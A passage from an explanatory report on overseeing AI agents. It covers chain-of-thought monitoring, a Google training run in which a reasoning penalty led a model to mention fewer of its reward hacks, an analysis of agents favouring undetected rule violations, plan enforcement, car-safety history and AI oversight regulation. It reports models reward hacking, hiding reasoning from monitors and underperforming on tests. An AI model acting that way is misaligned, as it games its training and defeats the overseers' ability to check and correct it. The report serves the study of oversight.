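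Another objection was that the model inside the agent could do the dangerous thinking itself and write harmless-looking text for the program around it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that the model did not know it was part of an agent and kept no memory between calls, so any long-term scheme would have to sit in the agent's files, where people could find it. The critics thought a capable model would easily recognise its situation from the prompt, and that it could work out the same scheme afresh on every call without storing it.

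Reinforcement learning became central to training agents, as the critics predicted, and reward hacking followed. By 2025, OpenAI researchers were catching it in a model doing coding tasks. This weakens Christiano's forecast but not his comparison, because he had always said the danger came from training large models end to end on results.

### What has to be true

Readable text makes an agent safer only if it reflects what drives the agent's actions, training doesn't teach the model to write something else, and a person or program reads it in time to intervene.

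By 2025 researchers were studying these conditions under the name chain-of-thought monitorability, the extent to which an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a "new and fragile opportunity". Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the paper, so competitors agreed that the opportunity was worth protecting. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes two ways to lose it, both of which have since become active concerns. Developers could change how they reward models, or they could adopt an architecture that lets models reason without writing.

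### Reasoning that never becomes text

According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a model must write out its reasoning to succeed at sufficiently hard tasks. People have long disagreed about how hard those tasks must be. Sceptics point out that a model forced to answer immediately still gets most questions right. Others reply that models do badly when they have to combine even two or three facts without writing anything down, which would make it difficult to plan a complicated deception silently.

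That reply depends on the model's depth, which developers can increase. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026) identifies the reported technique as "recurrent depth". A model with recurrent depth repeats part of its internal computation, so it can think for longer before it has to write anything.

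The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. Both men had signed the 2025 paper. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper called for developers to report this kind of change.

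Greater depth would let a model solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning. The text would still cover the hardest work, but less of the easier work. An agent might still need a long chain of thought to redesign the workshop's online shop, but not to decide to use a password it had found, even though that decision matters more for safety.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes testing which dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought. If it can do none of them, a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of noticing an attempt, but if it can do some, a clean chain of thought is only weak evidence that the model isn't attempting them.

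### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google accidentally tested the effect of training pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run did not lead to a production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

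Over the course of training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to it became 61% less frequent in the text. Anyone who watched only the text would have thought the problem was going away. The share of hacks not mentioned in the text rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If signs of hacking rose in proportion to actual hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions.

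This is one small run, and at the end the model's text still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so a monitor reading it would have caught many of them. The trend is worrying because the text became less informative while the behaviour got worse. A larger run with the same mistake could take that trend further.

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough either. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule adds *g* to the reward, the monitor catches a violation with probability *d*, and the penalty is *c*, then breaking the rule pays whenever

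*g* > *dc*.

Suppose a shortcut earns an agent 10 points and the penalty for being caught is 50. At a detection rate of 30%, the expected penalty is 15 points, so the agent loses on average by taking the shortcut. If further training makes the agent better at avoiding the monitor and detection falls to 15%, the expected penalty is only 7.5 points, and the agent gains on average. The training has then made the agent less safe under the same rules.

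Baum argues that similar incentives can favour motivated reasoning even if nobody grades the reasoning. An agent that persuades itself that a rule does not apply will take profitable shortcuts more often, and training can then strengthen both the self-persuasion and the shortcuts. The agent's text might accurately reflect its thinking and still sound innocent. A monitor would have difficulty flagging a sentence such as "The owner would surely want this finished tonight."

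Some models can also control their reasoning text to a surprising degree. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. Such scores belong in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, even though a model with this ability will not necessarily use it to hide anything. Google's report for Gemini 4 Argon already covers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them, which is very hard to judge from its answers alone.

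### Who reads the text

Most of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026, never went to look at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the rest mostly skimmed it. One had found that an agent was wrong about its own reasons around 10% of the time and sounded just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Software can read far more of an agent's reasoning than people can. In *CoT Monitoring*, published in 2025, OpenAI researchers had a second model read a coding agent's reasoning to look for reward hacking. This could work much better than watching only the agent's actions and outputs. The second model could even be weaker than the agent, which matters because the best models will eventually have no stronger model to supervise them.

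Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, withholds the agent's explanations from its reviewer. Both choices make sense because an agent's admission that something is wrong is much better evidence than its assurance that everything is fine. A product could therefore let a monitor use the agent's reasoning to raise an alarm, but never to justify an action that the reviewer would otherwise block.

People read plans, and Claude Code users reject 39% of them. But they later mistake an approved plan for a record of what happened. In the interview study, developers relied heavily on the plan when reviewing finished work because they assumed the agent had followed it. One said he looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did "in between". Another had reorganised his whole way of working around detailed specifications, ending in a list of tasks that the model could "blindly follow".

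The same developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere in the project. Another had noticed that after half an hour or an hour of work, agents did things he never asked for. The study did not measure how often agents departed from their plans. Its interviews date from the summer of 2025, so newer agents may well be more consistent. The interviewees' tasks were small, which left little room for the work to diverge from the plan, so the same habit is much riskier on a day-long task.

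### What a plan can commit an agent to

In most products, the plan is text that the model reads along with its other input and usually follows, but nothing outside the model checks the agent's actions against it. Software can enforce only the parts of a plan that it can check: which files and databases the agent may use, which operations it may perform and in what order, how many records it may change, and where it must stop.

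Suppose the developer of the workshop's online shop approves a plan to delete 63 test orders from a copy of the database. The software could turn that approval into permission to delete only those 63 records, but it could not check whether they are all tests. If three are genuine orders for 50p wood samples, the agent can follow the plan exactly and still delete them.

A plan can also fail because the agent takes it too literally. One interviewee gave the example of a route from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might write code that always stops at T, when a good programmer would have added a setting for how long to stop. No permission system can supply the judgement that the plan leaves to the agent.

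Products could use a plan in at least four ways. The table shows what would happen under each if the agent could not reach the copy and tried to delete orders from the live database instead.

| Use of the plan | Response to the attempt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The product displays it | None, unless the developer happens to notice | Depends on the model's cooperation |
| An automated reviewer compares each action with it | The reviewer should see the mismatch and block the action | The reviewer can misjudge what the plan allows |
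| Software turns it into permissions | The connection fails | Harm within the permissions still gets through |
| Software runs it as a fixed program | The program has no such step | The agent cannot adapt when the plan is wrong |

The last design limits the model most. The model writes the plan as a short program before it reads any orders, and ordinary software then carries out the steps. The software consults the model only for particular answers, such as whether an order looks like a test. An instruction that an attacker has hidden in a delivery note can at most corrupt one of those answers. It cannot add a step that emails the customer list to a stranger.

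Such strictness suits routine work, including much of bookkeeping, but works poorly for debugging, where the programmer often cannot know the second step before seeing the result of the first. Permissions are more flexible but, as the earlier tests showed, hard to get right. If the agent needs approval for every departure from the plan, the developer will soon face a stream of permission prompts again, with all their problems. A better rule would let the agent change its method freely and require new approval only before it affects something the plan did not mention, such as another database.

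This kind of enforcement works even if the agent's reasoning is unreadable or misleading, because the software never relies on it. The approved plan still has to be clear enough for a person to judge.

### Keeping the text readable, and who pays

The simplest protection is to avoid training pressure on the chain of thought by showing graders only the agent's actions and results. Google now follows this rule and, according to Dragan and Popa, cites the accidental run as an example of why.

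*CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor's verdict on the reasoning to the reward could produce agents that were both more capable and better behaved, as long as the training pressure stayed low. A developer who follows the rule and keeps that verdict out of the reward gives up this gain and has to deal with reward hacking in slower ways, such as fixing the tests that the agent has learned to cheat. The temptation to break the rule will be strongest when a launch is close and the monitor keeps finding problems, because penalising the reasoning would make the monitor's reports look better almost at once.

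Christiano favoured rewarding an agent for steps that an overseer judges sensible, regardless of their results. That would remove some of the incentive to game outcomes, though he conceded that it might not be competitive. Also, if the overseer reads the agent's justification before grading, training will reward persuasive justifications. A developer would have to keep the agent's private reasoning separate from the case it makes to the overseer, and grade only that case.

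Restricting architecture is likely to cost companies more. If recurrent depth makes models better, a company that refuses to use it sells a weaker product. Like the maker of an augmentation tool, the company also cannot easily charge customers for safety that protects other people. Voluntary restraint is therefore fragile, even among companies whose researchers signed the 2025 paper.

Measurement would at least show whether models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers a prompt that lets any capable model score reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). The scoring takes little enough compute to repeat with every release. A high score would not rule out deliberate concealment, but a sudden fall would be a good reason to ask what had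 changed. If models do stop reasoning in words, the *Concrete Roadmap* suggests training another model to translate their internal reasoning into text, although someone would then have to show that the translation was accurate.

Nearly all of these decisions belong to the few companies that train the leading models. The maker of an accounting agent can add a checkpoint or a better approval screen, but cannot restore reasoning that the underlying model no longer writes down. An augmentation tool depends less on that reasoning, because the bookkeeper looks at the invoice and makes the decision herself. For a small builder who wants to make agents safer, plan enforcement is more dependable because it runs in software the builder controls.

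## How cars gained safety features after they had won

The American car offers decades of evidence on how adding safety features to a dominant design turns out, whereas oversight features for AI agents are only a few years old. Petrol cars already dominated US transport by the 1950s, and most of their safety features came later, while the basic design stayed the same.

A safety feature has to pass four stages before it saves a life. Someone invents it, manufacturers fit it, people use it, and it proves effective in real crashes. The last three stages multiply:

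share of deaths prevented = share of cars fitted × share of people using it × cut in each user's risk.

*Buckling Up* (Transportation Research Board, 2004) reports that seat belts cut front-seat occupants' risk of death by about 45%. If every car has belts but only 12% of people wear them, belts prevent about 5% of deaths. At 86%, the American rate in 2012, they prevent about 39%. These estimates are somewhat too high, because people who don't buckle up also tend to speed and drink more, so they account for more than their share of serious crashes.

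Features can stall at any stage. The Regulatory Review notes that antilock brakes prevented crashes and injuries but did not reduce deaths. New features also take a long time to spread through the cars on the road. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that every new American car had electronic stability control by 2012, but only 20% of cars on the road did. (Stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid.) Some features, such as a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, work without any action by the driver, so they pass the third stage automatically. Seat belts do require the driver to act, and their history shows how much the third stage can matter.

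### Remedies that stayed on the shelf

Seat belts came to cars from aviation. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979) describes how researchers at Cornell University had police and doctors record the damage to cars and injuries to people in every wreck in their sample areas for 60 days. The results, published in December 1954, showed that being thrown from the car more than doubled a person's risk of significant injury, though many drivers believed that being "thrown clear" would save them. Cornell suggested seat belts and stronger door latches. Ford then compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 similar ones without, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%.

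General Motors (GM), the largest manufacturer, refused to help fund Cornell's work, while Ford and Chrysler contributed $600,000 between 1955 and 1957. GM's safety engineer also chaired an industry committee that concluded that seat belts were "not essential for safe driving" and that recommending them would be unethical until more was known. The committee's medical evidence included an experiment in which researchers used window-washers' belts to strap drugged dogs into a falling cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the industry never published it.

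GM held that preventing accidents was a job for driving instructors, police and road builders, and it feared that talk of crashes would frighten customers away. It could also point to Nash Motors, which had installed seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people were using only 1,000 of them.

In 1956 Ford tested the market for safety features with its "Lifeguard" models, which offered reinforced door locks, padded dashboards, breakaway mirrors and steering wheels with recessed hubs. Seat belts were a $9 option, according to The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, and Ronan puts the price of a front-seat pair at about $30 with installation. Ford soon dropped the campaign, and many in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell cars.

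Ronan disputes this. One in seven buyers of new Fords ordered belts, far more than the company had expected, even though the belts of the time were awkward and could stain clothes. That is impressive for an unfamiliar accessory, but it doesn't show that safety brought Ford extra customers. And if every manufacturer had sold belts at that rate, six in seven new cars would still have had none. Ronan also blames Ford's retreat for delaying action on car safety by almost a decade. That may give one company too much weight, but Ford, unlike the small firms that made belts, had the money to correct public misconceptions about them.

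### The government as a customer

Governments could get manufacturers to fit safety features without waiting for private buyers to demand them. State laws made front seat belts standard equipment in 1964. That August, a bill promoted by the Alabama congressman Kenneth Roberts became law as the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 88-515* (1964). It barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles that lacked safety devices chosen by its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration. The agency had a year to publish its standards, and manufacturers then had a year and 90 days to meet them.

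The agency had previously asked only for equipment that manufacturers already offered, but now it could specify what it wanted. Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* lists the 17 devices the agency required on 1967 models, including anchorages for seat belts, padded dashboards, impact-absorbing steering columns, safety door latches and dual braking systems.

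Manufacturers can decline government orders, so a purchasing rule doesn't force them to add safety features. But a company that has designed a safer steering column for government cars has already paid part of the cost of fitting it to all its others. Nobody can say how far the features would have spread this way, because President Lyndon Johnson signed a stronger law, which allowed the government to regulate every new car, 19 days before the purchasing standards took effect on 28 September 1966. The standards still gave regulators a head start, and several of the 17 devices reappeared in the rules that followed.

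### Nader, the hearings and the 1966 Acts

Deaths in cars and light trucks were rising quickly by then, from 28,183 in 1960 to 39,130 in 1966, according to Kahane's figures. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety in March 1965. That November a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused manufacturers of choosing style over safety and singled out GM's Chevrolet Corvair.

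Nader's main argument to the senators in February 1966 was that drivers would always make mistakes, so a car should protect people when they did. He called this protection a "second line of defense" and thought it deserved priority because it was easier to control than human behaviour and lasted longer.

GM had hired private detectives to find discrediting information about Nader. Weingroff recounts in *A Moment in Time* (2021) that two men followed Nader into a Senate office building the day after he testified. When the committee's staff director heard about this, he told Ribicoff that a strong safety bill was all but certain to pass. On 9 March GM admitted that it had investigated Nader, and its president apologised at a televised hearing two weeks later.

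Johnson had already sent Congress his proposals on 2 March, so the scandal probably strengthened a bill that was coming anyway. The Senate passed the vehicle bill 76 to 0 in June, and the House passed it 317 to 0 in August. A trade newspaper said the result was much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier.

Johnson signed two Acts on 9 September 1966. The Highway Safety Act supported state programmes for roads and drivers. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act authorised federal standards for new vehicles, and Congress intended to let the standards require more than current technology offered. The agency that enforced the standards became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970.

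One of its first 19 standards required lap and shoulder belts in the outer front seats of every new car from 1 January 1968, and lap belts in the other seats. In *How Ralph Nader Changed Car Safety in America*, Daugherty (2026) thinks that belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns might eventually have become standard anyway, but that Nader's campaign brought them sooner. The rule did not require the best available belt, the three-point design that joins the lap and shoulder straps, even though it was nearly a decade old. AAA Northeast notes that many manufacturers fitted two separate belts instead. NHTSA did not require three-point belts in front seats until 1973.

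### Belts that few people wore

The seat belt had now passed the second stage but stalled at the third. The figures below come from surveys that used different methods, so only the large changes mean much. Most are in *Buckling Up*, but the figure for the later 1970s is from the trade magazine *Automotive Fleet* and the one for 2012 is from Kahane.

| Cars observed | What encouraged people to buckle up | Share wearing a belt |
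|---|---|---|
| 1968–71 models | Advertising and education | 9–16% lap belt only, plus 1–6% lap and shoulder |
| 1973 models | Buzzer and light for at least a minute | 28% |
| 1974 models | Ignition interlock | 59–67% at first |
| All cars, later 1970s | Chime and light for up to eight seconds on new cars | About 20% |
| All cars, 1984 | First state belt law | 14% |
| All cars, 1992 | Belt laws in 42 states | 62% |
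| All cars, 2002 | Belt laws in 49 states, with stricter enforcement | 75% |
| All cars, 2012 | Continued laws and enforcement | 86% |

Advertising had little effect, so NHTSA turned to technology. It preferred air bags or automatic belts, which protect people without their having to buckle up, but technical and political obstacles delayed them. From January 1972 manufacturers could instead fit a light and a buzzer that went off when someone put the car in gear with a front belt unfastened.

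Drivers quickly found ways round the seat belt buzzer. Some left the belt permanently buckled and tucked it behind the seat. Others knotted the belt so that it could not retract, which made the sensor register it as in use. In one set of roadside counts, 25% of drivers wore belts in 1972 cars with the buzzer, compared with 23% in those without it.

### The car that would not start

From 15 August 1973, NHTSA responded to those tricks by requiring an ignition interlock in every new car without automatic protection. Sensors in the front seats and belts controlled the starter. The driver had to sit down before fastening the belt, so the car would not start if the belt was already buckled or knotted. Any front passenger had to buckle up too, and a warning sounded if anyone unbuckled during the trip.

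NHTSA had tested the interlock only once, on rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about half in cars with buzzers, and 56% in cars with the interlock. The difference between buzzer and interlock was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system they had tried if it were in their own car. This finding was more useful, because people have little reason to tamper with a rental car. Manufacturers then had only about six months' warning, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

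The interlock at first worked better than anything before it. Observers at 138 sites in and around six cities found 59% of drivers belted in 1974 cars, compared with 28% in 1973 cars. The share of people wearing both lap and shoulder belts rose even more, from 7% to 48%. A separate NHTSA survey of 19 cities put overall belt use in the 1974 cars at about 67%.

The gains then shrank as owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock, much as many Claude Code users have switched off permission checks. The interlock made no easy exception for harmless cases, so drivers had to buckle up even to let the engine idle or move the car a few yards. It inconvenienced them on every trip, though few would ever see the benefit. Most Americans did not yet wear belts, which were uncomfortable, and many doubted that belts helped.

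Many people wrote angry letters to Congress. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the House voted 339 to 49 to abolish the interlock requirement and the buzzer. The final law, dated 27 October 1974, barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or a warning sound lasting more than eight seconds after the driver turned the key.

NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In its follow-up study, observers at the Phoenix airport found that 13.1% of people driving rental cars with the new chime wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those driving rental cars with no reminder. The Transportation Research Board found no evidence that anyone had tested the eight-second standard before adopting it, and the standard was still in force 30 years later.

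The backlash therefore also affected later seat belt reminders. When a petitioner asked NHTSA in 1998 to require stronger ones, the agency replied that it lacked the authority. Ford voluntarily introduced one on some vehicles from the 2000 model year. About a minute into the drive, its chime returned for six seconds, paused for 30, and repeated this for up to five minutes. The car would still run if the driver ignored it. The Day cites a later survey in which more than 80% of people favoured better reminders but only 32% favoured an ignition interlock.

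### Laws that moved the numbers

Belt use recovered only when states made it compulsory, an idea that had not been popular either. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection by two to one over forcing people to buckle up with fines or devices like the interlock.

The manufacturers' position changed in 1984, when the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered them to phase in air bags or automatic belts from the 1987 model year. She said the government might drop the requirement if, by April 1989, states covering two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws requiring people to wear seat belts. This gave car companies a strong financial reason to want such laws, and they set up a group called Traffic Safety Now to lobby for them. New York passed the first such law in 1984, and by 1992, 93% of Americans lived under one.

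The companies did not get their reward, because too few people were covered by belt laws before the deadline. The country ended up with both belt laws and automatic protection. Automatic belts were a disappointment. In many of them, a motor drew a shoulder strap across the occupant, but the lap belt had to be fastened by hand, and people who forgot it could slide under the strap in a crash. Manufacturers soon switched to air bags with ordinary belts.

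Enforcement mattered as well as the law. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted and 69% in the other states, nearly all of which allowed a ticket only after a stop for something else. States also differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

Like the interlock, these laws compelled people to buckle up, but states passed them one at a time, when belts were better and their benefits were better known. An unbuckled driver could also still start the car and move it across the driveway, with little risk of a fine.

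### Counting the lives saved

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Prevented deaths can't be observed, so Kahane inferred the number from deaths that occurred.

If 1,000 drivers would die in head-on collisions with other vehicles while unbelted in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns would cut those deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Three-point belts would cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and air bags would cut that by 25.3%, to 381. The model uses these percentages to work backward from federal records. If the records show that 381 belted drivers died in such crashes in cars with all three features, it calculates that the features saved another 619. It repeats the calculation for other types of crash, other seats and other features.

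The number of lives saved each year by vehicle safety technologies rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012. It rose most steeply as seat belt laws took effect, from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988. By 2012 the technologies were preventing 56% of potential deaths in cars and light trucks. Actual deaths in those vehicles fell from 28,183 in 1960 to 21,696 in 2012, although Americans drove far more.

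Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, or 54%. Built-in features such as steering columns, door locks and side protection saved another 231,039, and frontal air bags saved most of the rest. The order in which the model removes the features partly determines this split but doesn't affect the total.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* extends the estimate to more than 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. Legal Reader's *Gratitude for Great Contributions to Humanity* (2025) quotes the exact figure as 865,706. The seven extra years seem to explain nearly all of the increase.

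Manufacturers made some of these safety improvements voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates these from the improvements that the standards required. It estimates that the technologies cost about $1 trillion in total and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits, including the value of longer and healthier lives. The standards account for 63% of the net benefit. Regulation may also have prompted some of the voluntary improvements, since a company that expects a rule has a reason to act early.

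### Did safer cars make drivers careless?

These estimates assume that people would have driven the same way without the safety features. The economist Sam Peltzman challenged that assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that a driver who feels better protected may take more risks, which shifts some of the danger to people outside the car.

Peltzman used data from before the federal standards to predict how many people would have died without them. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the standards, but he found that total deaths were about what he had predicted. There were signs that fewer car occupants and more pedestrians had died, which is the pattern his theory predicts.

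But Peltzman's data ended in the early 1970s, when few people wore belts and many older cars were still on the road. Kahane estimated that safety technologies prevented only about 5% of potential occupant deaths in 1972. An effect that small is easy to miss in national totals, so Peltzman's failure to find one is weak evidence that careless driving had cancelled it.

Later researchers had more data. In a 1981 study, Leon Robertson, who had also led the roadside counts of interlock cars, compared vehicles built before and after the standards. He found fewer occupant deaths in the newer ones, without a matching rise in pedestrian deaths. Robert Crandall and John Graham (1984) found some offsetting behaviour, but too little to cancel the benefit.

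Belt laws are a better test because states adopted them at different times. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used this variation and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. Their results are evidence against Peltzman's strong claim that drivers undo the whole gain, but the official count of lives saved by belts may well be too high.

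### Why the retrofit worked

Cars gained safety features partly because road deaths are easy to count. For each death, police file a report that records the vehicle and usually how the person died. In the 1950s, GM's safety engineer could say that nobody knew whether seat belts were any good. Once researchers could compare thousands of deaths in cars with and without a feature, that argument was no longer credible. The same records also showed that some measures, such as the eight-second chime, did nothing.

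The industry was also small enough to regulate. Four companies dominated American car manufacturing when Congress acted, so a single standard could change nearly every new car, and no company lost sales to a rival that left the feature out. NHTSA had no such control over drivers. It tried to control them with the interlock, which Congress stopped within about a year. Getting people to use the installed features took laws in dozens of states, police enforcement, and a federal rule that gave car companies a reason to help.

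Even with these advantages, progress was slow. Supporters of seat belts estimated in the mid-1950s that routine use would save at least 15,000 lives a year. By Kahane's count, all vehicle safety technologies combined did not save that many in a year until 1994.

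## How oversight features become standard across agents

The maker of an AI agent can add an oversight feature to every copy with one software update, whereas stability control reached American drivers only as they replaced their cars. If the maker doesn't want to add a feature, others can pressure it to. Once a few agents dominate, a feature can spread by five routes.

| Route | Who must act | How fast it reaches users | How it can become empty compliance |
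|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | The agent's maker | Days or weeks | Users ignore the feature or switch it off |
| Technical standard | Engineers from rival companies, then each maker | Usually years | Products exchange the right messages, but nobody checks the decisions behind them |
| Purchase requirement | A large customer | At the next contract or renewal | The supplier ticks a box on a questionnaire |
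| Insurance or audit condition | An insurer, or an auditor and its client | At the next renewal or audit | The client files records of approvals that nobody thought about |
| Law | Legislators, regulators and standards bodies | Years | The product has a stop button that nobody can press in time |

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, and the change began a week later. A default mostly affects people who never chose a setting. Anthropic left existing choices in place, and a company's administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off.

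A technical standard could let the furniture workshop's owner approve requests from its accounting agent and its shop agent on one screen, but it could not make the owner read them. Similarly, Zhu and Cai argue that MCP and Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to each other, help products work together but don't show that delegating a task is safe.

Large customers can require features that a workshop could only request. Safety features designed for government cars in the 1960s could spread to private buyers' cars. Features are less likely to spread this way in software, because a maker can switch one on for a single customer and leave it off for everyone else.

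Insurers could offer cheaper cover to firms whose agents keep reliable checkpoints. To set the price, they would need to know how often agents cause losses and who is liable, but the methods for determining both are still immature. Auditors can start sooner, but the company they audit usually pays them, and a weak audit may check only that a control exists.

### Few makers, impatient users

Concentration makes all these routes more effective. As with seat belts, the stages multiply:

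share of dangerous actions stopped = share of agent use in products with the feature × share of that use with it switched on × share of dangerous actions it catches.

Suppose two makers each have 40% of the market and both add automated reviewers to their agents. If users leave the reviewers on for 75% of their work and the reviewers catch 89% of dangerous actions, they stop about 53% of all dangerous actions, and each maker's decision accounts for about 27 points of that. If 200 small makers shared the same 80% of the market equally, each decision would contribute about a quarter of a point. In a concentrated market, a blind spot in a dominant product's reviewer also affects more users at once.

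Developers sometimes build similar oversight features even when no rule requires them. OpenAI's Operator agent asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it used sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a user approve an action, or take back control and change the action's details. LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building agents, lets people approve, edit or reject an action.

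Competition works against features that make people wait. If an agent pauses 20 times and the owner takes three minutes to notice and answer each time, the pauses add an hour to the job. A rival that pauses twice adds six minutes. The owner notices the lost hour every month but may never learn of an accident that a pause prevented. If only one maker adds pauses, it risks losing customers, so a rule for the whole industry, like the 1966 US car safety law, can help.

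Users can still get around such a rule. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of prompts, were bypassing permission checks entirely. It was easy to persuade people to use an automated reviewer because it removed interruptions, and Anthropic also stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computation it used. Plan approval and careful final review work only if people stop and think, so they are the features most likely to need outside pressure to become standard.

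### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty of this kind, in its Article 14. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
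- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the organisation that uses the system.

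Most office agents fall outside the article because they are not high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered under the list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, but the workshop's bookkeeping agent would not. Annex I also covers AI that serves as a safety component of regulated products such as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed that category by excluding AI meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or automation.

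The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, which would have applied to Annex III systems from August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it now applies to them from 2 December 2027, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows that the two standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard, on how AI providers manage quality, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. Companies therefore have no official European standard for what effective oversight means in practice.

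In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo says the postponement solved little. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gained time. That time will be useful if the standards bodies use it to decide how to test oversight; otherwise, companies will face the same uncertainty in December 2027.

### Voluntary guidance from Singapore and Washington

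The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced after a meeting in May, has a companion report on managing agents that includes human oversight among its ten principles. The report says people cannot approve every action in a long task, so they should make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between those points, they can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems for oversight.

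Agent developers should build the controls, and the organisations that use agents should choose the ones that fit their work. If an agent hands tasks to other agents, whoever runs the lead agent should keep oversight consistent across all of them. The companion report cites a Singapore government framework that calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any cases users have defined. Under those rules, the workshop's agent could match bank lines without approval but would need it before deleting customers' orders.

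Developers should also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but only if they have good evidence, which users' routine approvals do not provide. The consensus has no legal force.

American work on agent standards is also voluntary, and so far it deals mostly with security. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation. Identity matters for oversight because software can enforce a permission only if it knows which agent is asking and for whom it is acting. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, meant to inform later standards, and invited comments until 18 December. It also plans to update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents,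 according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

The guidance closest to oversight is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices include checking that monitors work, shutting down unwanted activity, and verifying containment before an agent resumes.

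### The White House accord

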